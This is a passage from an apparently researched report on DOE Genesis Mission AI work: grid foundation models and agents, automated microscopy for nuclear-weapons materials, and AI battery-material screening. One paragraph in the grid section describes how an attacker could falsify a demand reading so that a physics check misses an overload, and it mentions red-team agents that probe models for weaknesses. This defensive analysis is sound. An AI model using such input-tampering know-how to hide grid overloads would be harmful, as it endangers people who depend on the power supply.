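| Typical cost error, as released | 5.36% | 46.0% |
| Typical cost error after 1,000 examples | 1.36% | 1.08% |
| Cases with an overloaded line after 1,000 examples | 17.9% | 100% |
| Typical largest imbalance at any node after 1,000 examples | 56 MW | 56 MW |

The model trained on 100 examples had the lowest cost error for Texas, 0.44%, but its proposed settings overloaded at least one line in 24.1% of cases. The version trained on 1,000 examples had three times the cost error but fewer overloads. This is the three-node problem on a realistic scale, and it is strong evidence against judging a grid model by its average cost error.

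An inaccurate answer can still help as the first guess for a conventional solver. *GridSFM* (2026) reports up to 7.6 times fewer solver steps on a Texas grid. Kemabonta and colleagues measured time instead and found an average speedup of 1.55 times for South Carolina and 1.12 times for Texas, where the gain could have been due to chance. Using the old DC approximation as the first guess worked about as well, with speedups of 1.48 and 1.17 times respectively. These results give most users little reason to add the AI model to their solver, though the tests ran on ordinary processors and a different setup might favour it more.

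*PhyPro-FM* (2026), which presents another foundation model for contingency analysis, says that GridSFM and GENCO perform robustly across different grids. The results above suggest that this overstates their performance, at least on grids they were not trained on.

Brookhaven now leads a $14.2 million Genesis project to develop grid foundation models further. Its goal is to simulate 1 billion scenarios in 24 hours. At that rate, checking all 50 million pairs of line outages would take 72 minutes, but checking all groups of three would still take more than five months. NLR is a partner, but Brookhaven does not list PNNL as one.

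### Agents that run grid studies

A foundation model speeds up each calculation, but someone still has to decide which calculations to run. NLR is developing agents that help a user define a study, prepare the inputs, run the simulations, check the results and summarise them. The GridAI project also includes agents, and PNNL is helping design the systems for training and validating them.

Oak Ridge, one of the project's co-leads, has published two tests of such agents, although neither seems to be part of GridAI. In July, Tsybina and colleagues gave an agent tasks at six levels of difficulty. It could solve only tasks at the two easiest levels, such as finding every node where a new 100 MW customer could connect, and only on grids of 100 and 1,000 nodes. The third level required adding a 50 MW customer and testing the loss of each nearby component. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the agent tried to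 work out what counted as a contingency but never sent one to the solver. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it listed the failures in one attempt but did not finish the task.

Tsybina and colleagues blame much of this on the software around the language models, which lacked the necessary functions and reference material. A newer version can do the two easiest tasks on a grid with 10,000 nodes. The researchers also warn that some earlier successes were on easy grids. For example, Argonne's agent GridMind identified harmful single failures on standard test grids. The lines in those grids have no limits unless someone adds them, and without limits, a line carrying 90 MW can't count as overloaded.

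In September, Konjicija and Peleš asked four language models to find the most critical lines on a synthetic 200-node grid in Illinois. All four found that losing one line from a nuclear power station would raise costs by 21.6%. Two other line losses were more dangerous because they left no way to run the grid within its limits. All the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 found one of these. None found the other, probably because they did not search far enough down the list of heavily loaded lines.

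The grid has only 246 lines and transformers, so an ordinary program could have tested every one, which would have been safer than relying on an autonomous agent. An agent could still save time by setting up the program and explaining its results. Newer language models might well write the full test on their own, but a utility should not have to depend on that when it can require the agent to run the full test.

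How an agent reaches its answer also matters. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tested agents that searched for dangerous pairs of failures on a 39-node grid. Some wasted simulations by checking the same pair twice, and the agents differed in how well they supported their reports with evidence. An engineer who saw only the final answer would have missed these differences.

### Rare failures and confidential data

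Large blackouts are rare, so the records contain few examples for a model to learn from. The 200 terabytes do not solve this by themselves. They could hold almost 6,000 years of snapshots of a 10,000-node grid, saved every five minutes with four numbers per node (about 320 kilobytes per snapshot), but a model would learn little about a collapse from thousands of similar summer afternoons.

The usual solution is to simulate the missing failures. The software that generates GENCO's training data removes several components at once and includes cases in which lines exceed their limits. After training on the loss of single components, GENCO handled the loss of two on the same grid almost as well. But when Puech and colleagues trained it on many more examples of a grid close to collapse, it got better at those cases and worse at normal ones.

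GridSFM's built-in warning did not replace the need for such training. The conventional solver found no solution in two of the 500 Texas scenarios, but the model flagged neither at its standard setting. Two cases are too few to estimate how often the model would miss such cases. In South Carolina, the released version flagged all 500 scenarios, which is just as unhelpful.

IBM and its partners recommend keeping the conventional solver for difficult cases. GENCO would screen all the scenarios first, and software would then send those with a large imbalance or a broken limit to the solver to check. Brookhaven Lab presents this as a way to keep most of the AI model's speed without relying on its answers in critical cases.

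How well this method works depends on the thresholds. In the three-node grid, the faulty answer has an imbalance of 2.7 MW and a flow just below the limit. If the operator tolerates an imbalance of 3 MW and checks only flows above 88 MW, the method will miss the error. Checking every flow within 5% of its limit would catch it, but on a heavily loaded grid that could send a large share of cases back to the slow solver.

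Utilities are reluctant to share detailed data about their networks because it can show an attacker where the grid is weakest, and some of it is commercially valuable. NLR has worked on federated learning, which lets utilities train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Each utility trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central computer, which combines them. These changes can sometimes still reveal something about the raw data.

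Developers can also train on synthetic grids, but Puech and colleagues point out that there is no established way to tell whether good results on synthetic grids will carry over to a real grid. They had access, under security controls, to a year of data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-node network and checked their model against it, which makes their evidence more convincing than a test on synthetic grids alone.

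PNNL has not named the grid operators that are to test the GridAI model. Other Genesis projects have named partners, and Brookhaven's include Con Edison, National Grid, Alabama Power and New York's grid operator. PNNL's Casey Burleyson is also a co-investigator on a grid resilience project led by Arizona State University, which will work with grid operators on practical tools, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026).

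### Responsibility and attack

A model cannot be held accountable if an operator follows its advice and the power goes out. NLR says human experts remain responsible for reviewing assumptions, validating outputs and approving decisions. This assigns responsibility, but it does not ensure that the experts have a real chance to find mistakes. For example, an engineer who had to check 10,000 cases in three hours would have about one second for each.

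People will have to rely on software to choose which cases they review. PNNL's work on interpretability could help if the model identifies which failure causes an overload and which line it affects, because an engineer can quickly check that with a conventional solver. It would help less with an overload the model missed, because there would be no warning to explain. The laboratories do not seem to have published any rule for dividing blame or costs between a utility and a model's developers.

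DOE acknowledges that utilities have a low tolerance for risk and limited capacity to develop new technology. It offers them test sites, including NLR's ARIES platform and a critical infrastructure test range at Idaho National Laboratory. A utility could run a model at one of these sites, or alongside its existing software, and compare the model's results with the software's for a year before any operator acted on the model's advice. This would be slow, but it would produce a record of the overloads the model missed, which most published tests lack.

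Attackers could tamper with the model, its training data or the measurements it receives. Suppose someone changes the city's demand reading from 90 to 87 MW. After the direct line fails, both the AI model and a perfect conventional solver would calculate a flow of 87 MW, which is below the limit. The physics check would miss the error because the false figures still balance at every node.

Other meters can reveal the change. If the power station reports an output of 90 MW, the missing 3 MW should alert the operator, unless the attacker has altered that reading too. GENCO handled noisy and faulty measurements fairly well in tests of state estimation, especially on small grids. But those errors were random, while an attacker would choose errors that are consistent with each other.

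PNNL is responsible for some of the project's defences, and its scientists lead the ModCon group whose agents attack new models to find weaknesses. For a grid model, they would need to search for small changes in the inputs that hide an overload and test whether operators would notice the changes.

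## Automated microscopy of nuclear-weapons materials

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needs evidence that metal made by a new process behaves like the old metal, and it currently has to get that evidence without exploding a weapon. PNNL's microscopy project, Autonomous Characterization of Materials Across Scales (ACMAS), is meant to collect some of that evidence faster.

NNSA plans to run seven warhead programmes at once and wants $8.8 billion to modernise production in fiscal 2027, 65% more than its regular 2026 budget for that work, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Many of the country's facilities and specialists for processing uranium and plutonium declined or disappeared after the Cold War, according to PNNL's *Nuclear Material Science*. PNNL has since rebuilt small production lines for both metals. Its uranium line runs from scrap recovery to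 casting and machining, so the laboratory can change a step and examine the resulting metal.

### Why the same alloy can behave differently

A metal part looks uniform to the eye but consists of many small crystals, called grains. They form as the molten metal solidifies, and faster cooling usually makes them smaller. Smaller grains generally make a metal stronger because the boundaries between them block the slipping inside crystals that lets metal bend. Metallurgists estimate the effect with the Hall–Petch relation:

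σ = σ₀ + k/√d

Here σ is the stress at which the metal starts to bend permanently, d is the average grain diameter, and σ₀ and k are constants for that metal. Reducing the grains from 100 to 25 micrometres doubles the second term. A new mould that cools castings faster could therefore alter a part's strength without changing its chemical composition.

Grains can also belong to different phases, which are regions with their own crystal structure or composition. The differences between phases are extreme in plutonium, whose alpha phase is dense and brittle, while its delta phase is easier to shape and takes up about a quarter more space for the same mass. Inclusions, such as specks of oxide or carbide trapped in the metal, are a third feature to check. One large inclusion can start a crack in an otherwise sound part.

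Grains, phases and inclusions together make up most of a metal's microstructure, which PNNL says dictates how well a material performs its intended job. The microstructure can also change after a part leaves the factory, for example through corrosion or radiation, so two parts that match when new may differ 20 years later.

A scanning electron microscope can show all three features. It moves a narrow beam of electrons across the sample, and detectors record the electrons and X-rays that come off at each point. Some electrons show the shape of the surface. Others bounce back more often from heavy atoms, so an oxide inclusion looks darker than the uranium around it. The X-rays identify the elements. With the sample tilted, another detector can map the orientation of each grain's crystal lattice.

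This information comes only from the surface or just below it, so technicians have to cut and polish the metal to see the grains inside. The microscope can show why two pieces might differ in strength, but technicians still have to pull each piece apart to find out whether they do.

### Why one image can mislead

The area an image covers shrinks with the square of the magnification. An image at 3,500 times magnification covers 1/49 of the area of an image at 500 times, and at 24,500 times it would take 2,401 images to cover the area of one image at 500 times. Microscopists therefore usually photograph a small part of the sample and hope that it represents the rest.

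Covering the face of a polished sample 1 centimetre square would take 10,000 detailed images if each were a tenth of a millimetre wide. At one image a minute, that is about a week of continuous work. If the metal has one harmful inclusion per square millimetre, the face has about 100 of them. But a microscopist who took 50 images at random places would have a 61% chance of seeing none, and would need about 300 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

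The sample may also differ from the rest of the part it was cut from. The edge of a casting usually cools faster than the centre, so a piece from the edge can have smaller grains. Even a perfect map of that piece would then give the wrong grain size for the centre. ACMAS can help only by making it practical to examine more pieces.

### How software can choose where to look

In each cycle, ACMAS has to choose where to look next based on the images it already has. PNNL has not published its method for doing this, but published systems, including an earlier one from PNNL, show the options.

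PNNL's earlier system used a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin sample. *An Automated Scanning Transmission Electron Microscope Guided by Sparse Data Analytics* (Olszta, Hopkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of the system on flakes of molybdenum trioxide. The microscope first photographed an area in a fixed grid of overlapping images. A user divided one of the first images into small squares and marked two to ten examples of each feature of interest, such as flakes lying flat or standing on edge. Software then classified every square in every image and passed the coordinates to the controller, which could return the microscope to features of the chosen type for a closer look.

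Ordinary image-recognition networks typically need from 100 to more than 10,000 labelled images. A method that needs only a handful suits a laboratory that has processed fewer than ten samples of an important alloy in three years. The user can also change the examples during an experiment, such as after noticing an unexpected kind of particle.

Returning the microscope to the right place was harder because the motors that move the sample do not always stop at the position set by the software. Olszta and colleagues therefore wrote a program that slides neighbouring images over each other until their features match. They proposed automatic returns only at magnifications of about 20,000 to 25,000, because position errors and loss of focus get worse above that. They did not report how often the software misclassified a flake or how much time it saved, so their system is good evidence that PNNL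 can build such a loop but little evidence of its accuracy.

A person has to know what to look for before marking examples. *AutoRASOR* (Zhang, Taha and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanning electron microscope at the University of Toronto that explores an unfamiliar material without that prior knowledge.

1. The microscope takes an image at low magnification, and software divides it into 196 patches.
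2. DINOv3, a vision model that Meta trained on more than a billion images, converts each patch into a list of 384 numbers. Patches that look alike get similar lists.
3. Software picks one patch at random and then keeps adding the patch that differs most from all those it has already picked. The microscope zooms in on each.
4. From these close-ups, a statistical model predicts where zooming in would reveal the most varied detail. The microscope goes there next, and the model updates its predictions after each batch of images.

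The third step prevents the microscope from photographing the same thing repeatedly. For example, if each patch were described by a single number, and those numbers were 10, 11, 12, 40 and 90, a search that started at 10 would go to 90, then 40, and leave 11 and 12 until last because they are almost the same as 10.

The fourth step uses a quantity that Zhang and colleagues call ambiguity:

A(x) = E[ ‖Y − E[Y | x]‖² | x ]

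Here x is how a patch looks from far away, Y is how it looks close up, and E means the average over all patches that look like x. Suppose four similar grey patches have the values 5, 5, 5 and 5 close up. Their ambiguity is 0, and a fifth close-up image would probably add little. If the values are 1, 9, 1 and 9, the average is still 5 but the ambiguity is 16, so the microscope should take more close-up images of similar patches.

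To test the method, Zhang and colleagues photographed every patch in six regions of two catalysts and checked which patches each strategy would have chosen. Picking patches that looked different gave a more varied set than random choice and represented the region about equally well. The ambiguity search found the rarest structures but represented the region less well. Early in the search on simulated materials, random choice needed an average of 1.7 times as many images to cover the same range of structures.

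ACMAS would probably need both strategies, because a representative set is better for estimating average grain size or the share of each phase, while the ambiguity search is better for finding a rare inclusion. But the two catalysts were coatings on glass and titanium, so the results may not carry over to a polished uranium alloy.

In a third method, an operator defines what makes a measurement interesting, and software learns which parts of the material are likely to yield such measurements, according to an abstract from IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. This could work well if engineers already knew that one property, such as the concentration of an impurity, determined whether a part was acceptable. It could easily miss a problem that nobody had thought to include in the definition.

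### Agents that operate the microscope

PNNL calls ACMAS an "agentic framework", so language models will probably do more than choose locations. They may set up the microscope, call analysis programs and decide when to stop. Johnson and Abshire (2026), two researchers at the microscope maker Carl Zeiss, tested this kind of control on an X-ray microscope. Their paper, *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, compared 105 versions of an agent system on 53 tasks.

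The study tested whether past results could predict which versions would pass. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.78 for new versions on familiar tasks, but only 0.55 for tasks the prediction model had not seen. The best agent on a general microscopy test may therefore not be the best on a laboratory's own alloy. Systems with one agent passed about as many tests as those with two, and used up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test.

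In a more realistic trial, the agent had to centre a plastic cube, measure it, scan it and count the pores wider than 1 millimetre, of which there were five. The agent completed the whole job in some runs, but finding the pores was the least reliable step across three repeats because it wrote new analysis code each time. Moving the sample was more reliable because fixed, calibrated programs did the calculations.

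Johnson and Abshire used Claude Sonnet 4 for the final comparison. Newer models would probably write better code, but ACMAS should still use the same measuring program for every sample. If an agent writes one program for the old metal and another for the new, a measured difference between the metals could come from the programs.

### What a twelvefold gain requires

Aaron Luttman's target is ten samples every three months, up from fewer than ten in three years. That twelvefold increase falls well short of the "orders-of-magnitude" gain he said the stockpile needs. Two orders of magnitude would mean up to about 330 samples a year. Both statements could be right if ACMAS also examined each sample much more thoroughly. For example, examining ten times the area on each of 12 times as many samples would cover 120 times the area. But PNNL has not set a target for area, so outsiders can check only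 the twelvefold goal.

The old rate works out to more than 110 days per sample and the new one to about nine. Luttman said his team "had the opportunity" to process the earlier samples, which suggests that funding, access to the metal or time on the instruments may have limited how many it could process. If so, part of the gain could come from a larger programme rather than from AI.

Published results suggest that a 12-fold gain is ambitious and that automated imaging alone would not achieve it. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From 44 Hours to 10* (2026) describes an automated X-ray microscope that cut the analysis of air-pollution samples from 44 hours to 10, a 4.4-fold gain. Running a machine for all 168 hours of the week instead of a 40-hour working week gives a 4.2-fold gain. If the machine also needed 1.7 times fewer images, as in the Toronto simulations, the total gain would be about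 7-fold. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different instruments and materials.

Imaging is also only one step. PNNL recently had to put polishing equipment in a glovebox, work out how to polish plutonium metal, and write safety procedures before it could analyse gram quantities of the metal, according to a PNNL project summary (2026). Solid pieces of alloy need cutting and polishing, but PNNL staff have a cheaper method for small plutonium particles. They stick the particles to a special adhesive that costs about $30 and carry them safely to the microscope, which avoids putting a million-dollar instrument in a glovebox, according to PNNL (2024).

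PNNL has not published how long each step takes, but if these steps took 20 of the original 110 days for each sample, even a microscope that finished instantly would raise the rate only 5.5 times, unless technicians prepared several samples at once. AI has already made predicting and synthesising new materials much faster, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes characterisation as the "arbiter" between the two. In a radioactive laboratory, polishing samples could easily become the next bottleneck.

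### Faster images do not prove that two metals match

A microscopist who finds no clear difference between a few samples has not shown that the materials are equivalent, because so few samples can miss a real difference. To show equivalence, engineers first have to decide how large a difference they can accept and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

In the invented example below, engineers accept a difference of up to 5 micrometres in average grain size. The new metal's grains are 2 micrometres larger on average, and samples of each metal typically vary by 6 micrometres. The range in the second column is the usual 90% confidence interval for an equivalence test.

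| Samples of each metal | Plausible difference, in micrometres | Equivalent within 5? | Time at ACMAS's target rate | Time at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5.1 to 9.1 | Not shown | 3 months | At least 3 years |
| 20 | −1.2 to 5.2 | Not quite shown | 1 year | At least 12 years |
| 40 | −0.2 to 4.2 | Yes | 2 years | At least 24 years |

The best argument for ACMAS is that a comparison of this kind would take two years at the target rate, whereas at the old rate it would take longer than many careers. Taking more images of each sample can't replace having separate samples, because a thousand images of one casting give a very good measurement of that casting but don't show how much the next one will differ.

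Grain size is only one property, and NNSA's designers would also need similar evidence for phases, inclusions and impurities, as well as mechanical tests to check that the microstructure has the expected effect. They would also have to consider ageing, which microscopy cannot speed up. However, a new metal could have a somewhat different microstructure and still work equally well. Luttman's criterion is that the materials "behave the same way", which is more useful than requiring identical images but takes more kinds of tests to establish.

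PNNL is also working on ways to reduce the number of samples needed. It is developing sensors that check a product during manufacture without cutting it, and models that predict the product's microstructure from the process settings. ACMAS could supply data to test those models. If the models became accurate enough, a factory might examine only an occasional part under the microscope.

### Errors an automated search could introduce

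Searching for rare features can distort a comparison between materials even when every measurement is correct. Suppose inclusions appear in 2% of possible images of the old metal and 4% of the new. For each metal, the software images 60 random places and 40 where it has correctly predicted an inclusion. On average, about 41 of the 100 images of the old metal and 42 of the new will show an inclusion. Comparing only these counts would almost hide the twofold difference between the metals.

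The remedy is to estimate the frequency of inclusions from the random images only and use the others to study what inclusions look like. This works only if the system records why it took each image. AutoRASOR does so by storing each image with the score that led the microscope to that spot.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their ambiguity search could also keep returning to artifacts because they look unusual. Electric charge can build up on a poorly conducting speck and make it glow, and dirt or a polishing scratch can look like a real feature. The software might then report that a batch of polished alloy was full of defects when a technician had used a worn polishing pad.

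Software trained to recognise grains, pores and oxide may misclassify an unfamiliar defect as one of these, and new manufacturing processes are likely to produce unfamiliar defects. Position errors could make the software count an inclusion twice where two images overlap. If the microscope's focus or brightness drifts over several weeks, imaging all the old metal before the new metal would make the drift look like a change in the material. Alternating the two, with labels that hide which is which, would avoid this.

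Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, keeps people more closely involved. Its AI inspects ceramic weapons parts and ranks possible defects so that an inspector sees the most suspicious first. Without the ranking, an inspector might spend 45 minutes on a part before finding a defect on the last side. The inspector always makes the final decision, according to R&D World. ACMAS collects data and does not approve parts, which reduces the risk of PNNL's plan for "little-to-no human intervention." But nobody can review an inclusion that the microscope never examined, so people should regularly check some of the areas it skipped.

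### NNSA's AI programme and ACMAS's place in it

NNSA pays for much of its AI work through a programme called Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security. In fiscal 2026 it awarded about $50 million to 21 projects at 13 laboratories, plants and other sites, according to Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL). SRNL leads two of the projects, one on manufacturing and qualification and another, with the Nevada National Security Sites, on discovering materials.

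Neither PNNL nor SRNL has publicly identified ACMAS as one of the 21 projects, although it would fit the programme well because both concern AI, materials and manufacturing for NNSA. PNNL does not appear to have named any others that it runs under the programme. It has not disclosed ACMAS's budget, end date or partner sites. Luttman said the results would go to NNSA's "design laboratories and production plants", but those sites are not necessarily partners in the work.

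By early December 2026, PNNL did not seem to have published a progress report on ACMAS. Some secrecy is normal for weapons materials, so the lack of a report is weak evidence of failure. Without one, the public has no measured result to compare with Luttman's target.

The 2025 tax and spending act also gave NNSA $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI", according to the agency. Federal law now restricts any AI money NNSA receives from fiscal 2026 onwards to its nuclear security missions, according to a copy of the US Code on CustomsMobile. NNSA therefore cannot spend that money on general science, though a method it funds could still be useful elsewhere.

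Within a week of the Genesis Mission executive order, NNSA (2025) asked outside organisations for information about "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". The agency plans to combine the mission's shared AI infrastructure with research on its own problems, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026). PNNL has not said whether ACMAS will use that infrastructure or keep its images on separate, more secure computers.

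### Weapons work and civilian nuclear energy

ACMAS is separate from the Genesis Mission's civilian nuclear challenge, although PNNL's headline for the February announcement called the work "Nuclear Science", which could suggest power stations. The civilian challenge's targets are to build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). PNNL has separate Genesis awards for civilian nuclear work.

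According to PNNL's *Microscopy for Nuclear Energy Materials*, the lab also uses its Radiological Microscopy Suite, where Olszta and colleagues built their automated microscope, to examine materials for current and future power reactors. The equipment used therefore doesn't show whether a project is for weapons or energy. PNNL also develops low-enriched uranium alloys as fuel for research reactors, so that those reactors no longer need uranium that could go into a bomb. Luttman referred to the "most important uranium alloys" in a discussion of the stockpile, but PNNL has not named the alloy he meant, and it may not be the one used in the fuel work.

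ACMAS is weapons work because PNNL states that it supports NNSA's modernisation of the stockpile. A project's purpose is a better guide to whether it is weapons work than the metal or microscope involved. The same test separates the two products of a commercial power station in Tennessee, which generates civilian electricity while irradiating rods that PNNL designs to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen, for nuclear weapons.

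### The dispute over faster weapons work

Critics say that most public descriptions of the Genesis Mission emphasise science and understate its military side. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that seven of the 26 challenges focus on nuclear weapons and national security. This count is low because it omits the challenge on materials for the deterrent, the closest match for ACMAS.

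The criticism applies less to PNNL's own announcement. Its headline was vague, but in the text PNNL states plainly that the work serves "the U.S. nuclear weapons stockpile".

People also disagree about whether this use of AI is a big change. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers", which weapons laboratories have used for decades. He puts possible uses on a scale from checking the grammar of a policy memo to deciding on a nuclear launch, which he says nobody is proposing. ACMAS is much closer to the grammar check, since an error would produce a bad measurement that engineers could still catch in other tests. Lin also warned that many people treat AI as an oracle. With ACMAS, the danger would be that an engineer might accept a neat map of a sample without checking which areas the microscope had not examined.

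NNSA justifies such work on grounds of safety and reliability. It has to report to the president and Congress every year on whether the weapons are safe, secure and militarily effective. Parts age, and factories sometimes have to replace them with parts made in a different way, so it helps to know how the new metal differs from the old. Even someone who wants far fewer nuclear weapons could accept this argument for the ones that remain.

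NNSA is developing new weapons as well as maintaining old ones. Its 2027 budget request includes work on a warhead for a new sea-launched cruise missile, and it wants to be able to make at least 80 plutonium cores a year as close to 2030 as possible. The request also includes $499 million for a programme to speed up the design and delivery of new nuclear capabilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*. The same proposal would cut funding for the cleanup of past weapons production from $8.6 billion to $8.2 billion. In June, NNSA presented a test vehicle called Aires Tide as proof that AI and 3D printing can shorten the time from design to flight, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* (2026).

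Luttman said ACMAS would give NNSA "new options for materials and manufacturing", and a faster way to approve a metal is useful for both replacement parts and new warheads. Opponents of new weapons therefore have good reason to see ACMAS as removing one source of delay. Whether that is a harm or a benefit depends mainly on whether the United States should build those weapons.

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, makes a narrower objection that even supporters of the weapons could share. It argues that AI could speed up weapons work without improving the public's ability to examine it. Approving materials faster could also change the waste, emissions and hazardous substances at a site before neighbours can respond. The group wants independent checks of AI systems, written records of uncertainty, clear rules on when staff may use AI,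 and a person accountable for any wrong advice the AI gives. It wrote about Livermore, but residents of Richland also live with the waste from decades of plutonium production.

PNNL could meet part of this demand without revealing anything about weapons. It could run ACMAS on an ordinary steel with a known number of inclusions, have another laboratory examine the same pieces by hand, and publish how many inclusions each missed. Olszta and colleagues at PNNL have already tested their microscope on a harmless oxide and released the images.

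## Company partners and what they bring

PNNL and Microsoft announced a joint battery project in January 2024. In that project, a fast automated step soon had to wait for slow laboratory work, a problem that could also slow ACMAS. Two years after the announcement, PNNL called the Genesis Mission a "monumental expansion" of that kind of collaboration.

### From 32 million candidates to one

Microsoft and PNNL were looking for a solid electrolyte, which must let ions (charged atoms) pass between a battery's electrodes while blocking electrons. The liquid electrolyte in most lithium batteries can burn, so a solid one that worked as well would be safer.

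In *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took known crystal structures and swapped in other elements from a list of 54. They then filtered the results, running the fastest calculations first.

| Stage | Candidates left | Who or what did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping elements in known crystals | 32,598,079 | Ordinary software |
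| Predicted to be stable | 589,609 | AI |
| Enough lithium, and electrons cannot pass | 8,795 | AI |
| Withstands a battery's voltages | 583 | AI, then a physics check |
| Lithium moves easily | 147 | Physics simulation, with AI calculating the forces |
| Affordable, soft and light | 23, of which 18 had new compositions | AI predictions, with criteria from PNNL's scientists |
| Chosen for the laboratory | 4 | Scientists |
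| Formed the predicted structure | 1 | Chemists |

The AI model was trained on 117,970 materials to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. According to Microsoft's *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024), such models are 1,500 times faster than density functional theory, the standard way to calculate a material's properties from quantum mechanics. They are also less accurate, so the team repeated the important calculations with the slower method. Microsoft counts about 800 candidates after the AI steps. The paper doesn't give that figure, so the physics check probably cut the 800 to 583.

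Next, the team simulated how fast lithium spreads through each crystal at two temperatures. An ion needs energy to hop from one site to the next, and heat makes hops more frequent:

D = D₀ e^(−E/kT)

D is the rate of spreading, E the energy barrier, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant and D₀ a constant for the material. Dividing the result at 1,200 kelvin by the result at 800 removes D₀:

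D(1200) / D(800) = e^((E/k)(1/800 − 1/1200))

A barrier of 0.4 electronvolts gives a ratio of about 7. The team rejected anything higher because a high barrier makes lithium slow down sharply as the battery cools.

PNNL's scientists helped set the last filters, which removed materials that contained costly elements such as scandium or were too stiff to press closely against an electrode. The screening took less than 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines, which are rented shares of a cloud company's servers.

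### A weak conductor

The four materials that chemists tried to make in the laboratory were all yttrium chlorides. They ground the ingredients together by hand, pressed them into pellets, sealed the pellets in quartz and heated them for five hours. Three recipes produced the same well-known form of Li₃YCl₆. Only Na₂LiYCl₆ formed the structure the team had predicted, which is also the structure of the known compound Na₃YCl₆.

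At 100 °C the new material had a conductivity of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ siemens per centimetre, compared with 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ for Na₃YCl₆. Chen and colleagues call this a gain of more than two orders of magnitude, but the ratio between their own figures is about 37.

The result was also far below the simulated conductivity of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ S/cm at 27 °C. The measured barrier of 0.6 electronvolts implies a conductivity of only 2 or 3 × 10⁻⁸ S/cm at that temperature, several thousand times less than predicted. Part of the gap may be because the simulation modeled a perfect crystal at 700 kelvin or more, whereas the chemists tested a pressed powder. A barrier of 0.6 electronvolts would also have failed the team's filter, since it gives a ratio of about 18.

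Known related compounds have much higher ionic conductivity. *Investigation of Structure, Ionic Conductivity, and Electrochemical Stability of Halogen Substitution* reports 5 × 10⁻⁵ S/cm for Li₃YCl₆ at 30 °C and 5.36 × 10⁻³ S/cm for a version with bromine in place of most of the chlorine. So the compound from the three failed recipes is probably a better conductor than the compound from the successful one.

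Live Science's *Scientists used AI to build a low-lithium battery from a new material* reports that the best candidate was ten times less conductive than today's liquid electrolytes, which typically reach about 10⁻² S/cm. That comparison fits the simulated values for two of the materials that never formed, but not the measured conductivity of Na₂LiYCl₆.

Microsoft's claim of about 70% less lithium holds only for the electrolyte. Na₂LiYCl₆ has one lithium atom where Li₃YCl₆ has three, a saving of 67%. A lithium-ion battery holds most of its lithium in the electrodes, so the saving for a whole battery would be much smaller.

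PNNL built a working battery with the material and tested it at room temperature and at about 80 °C. PNNL (2024) acknowledged in its announcement that the compound needed more optimisation to compete with published benchmarks. Utility Dive reported that the researchers warned the compound might not work at scale.

The work appeared that summer in the Journal of the American Chemical Society under the title *Accelerating Computational Materials Discovery with Machine Learning and Cloud High-Performance Computing*. In September 2024, researchers were still studying whether the candidates would suit commercial products, according to PNNL's *From Simulation to Synthesis* (2024). Microsoft still referred to "potential battery applications" in February 2026, and neither partner seems to have announced a product since.

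### Why the laboratory became the bottleneck

The screening took just over three days, about 1% of the total time. PNNL then needed almost nine months to go from the list of candidates to a working battery. Science News Explores' *Artificial intelligence helped design a new type of battery* reports that about six months passed between the first attempt at synthesis and the battery. At that pace, one team would need nine years to take all 18 new compositions through the same process one after another.

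This is the main argument for robotic laboratories. MatSource Tech, a Chinese startup, has a robotic platform that can make and test more than 100 solid-electrolyte samples a day, according to *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (Cheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026). At 100 a day, a robot could try each of the 583 candidates once in six days. Testing all 589,609 stable materials would take about 16 years, so AI would still have to narrow the list. One try is often not enough, as the three failed recipes show.

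A faster laboratory could also use looser filters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filters would have rejected most known electrolytes, including some of the most studied. The team also left out crystals with disordered atoms, although many fast lithium conductors are disordered.

Speed would help more if the results improved the next round of predictions. Cheng and colleagues classify the Microsoft project as screening followed by targeted tests, which falls short of a closed loop. The failures contained useful information. Chemists judge a compound's stability by how far its energy is above that of the most stable alternative. The material that formed had a gap of 15 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and the three that did not form had gaps of 24, 32 and 39. Four cases are too few to set a limit, but a robot could collect hundreds.

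Berkeley Lab has a Genesis project in which AI agents will propose materials, test them in its robotic A-Lab and learn from each cycle. The lab hopes to speed up the process 100-fold.

### How companies join the mission

On 18 December 2025, DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. The organisations include chip makers such as NVIDIA and AMD, cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Smaller companies include Periodic Labs and Radical AI, which use AI to search for materials.

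A memorandum of understanding usually records what two sides hope to do without obliging either to pay or deliver anything. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), some signatories already had projects with DOE or its laboratories, but others had only expressed interest. Michael Kratsios called all of them "new research partnerships", which was premature for those that had only expressed interest.

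Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership with DOE that could affect work at all 17 laboratories. DOE is also building supercomputers with AMD, Oracle and NVIDIA, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026).

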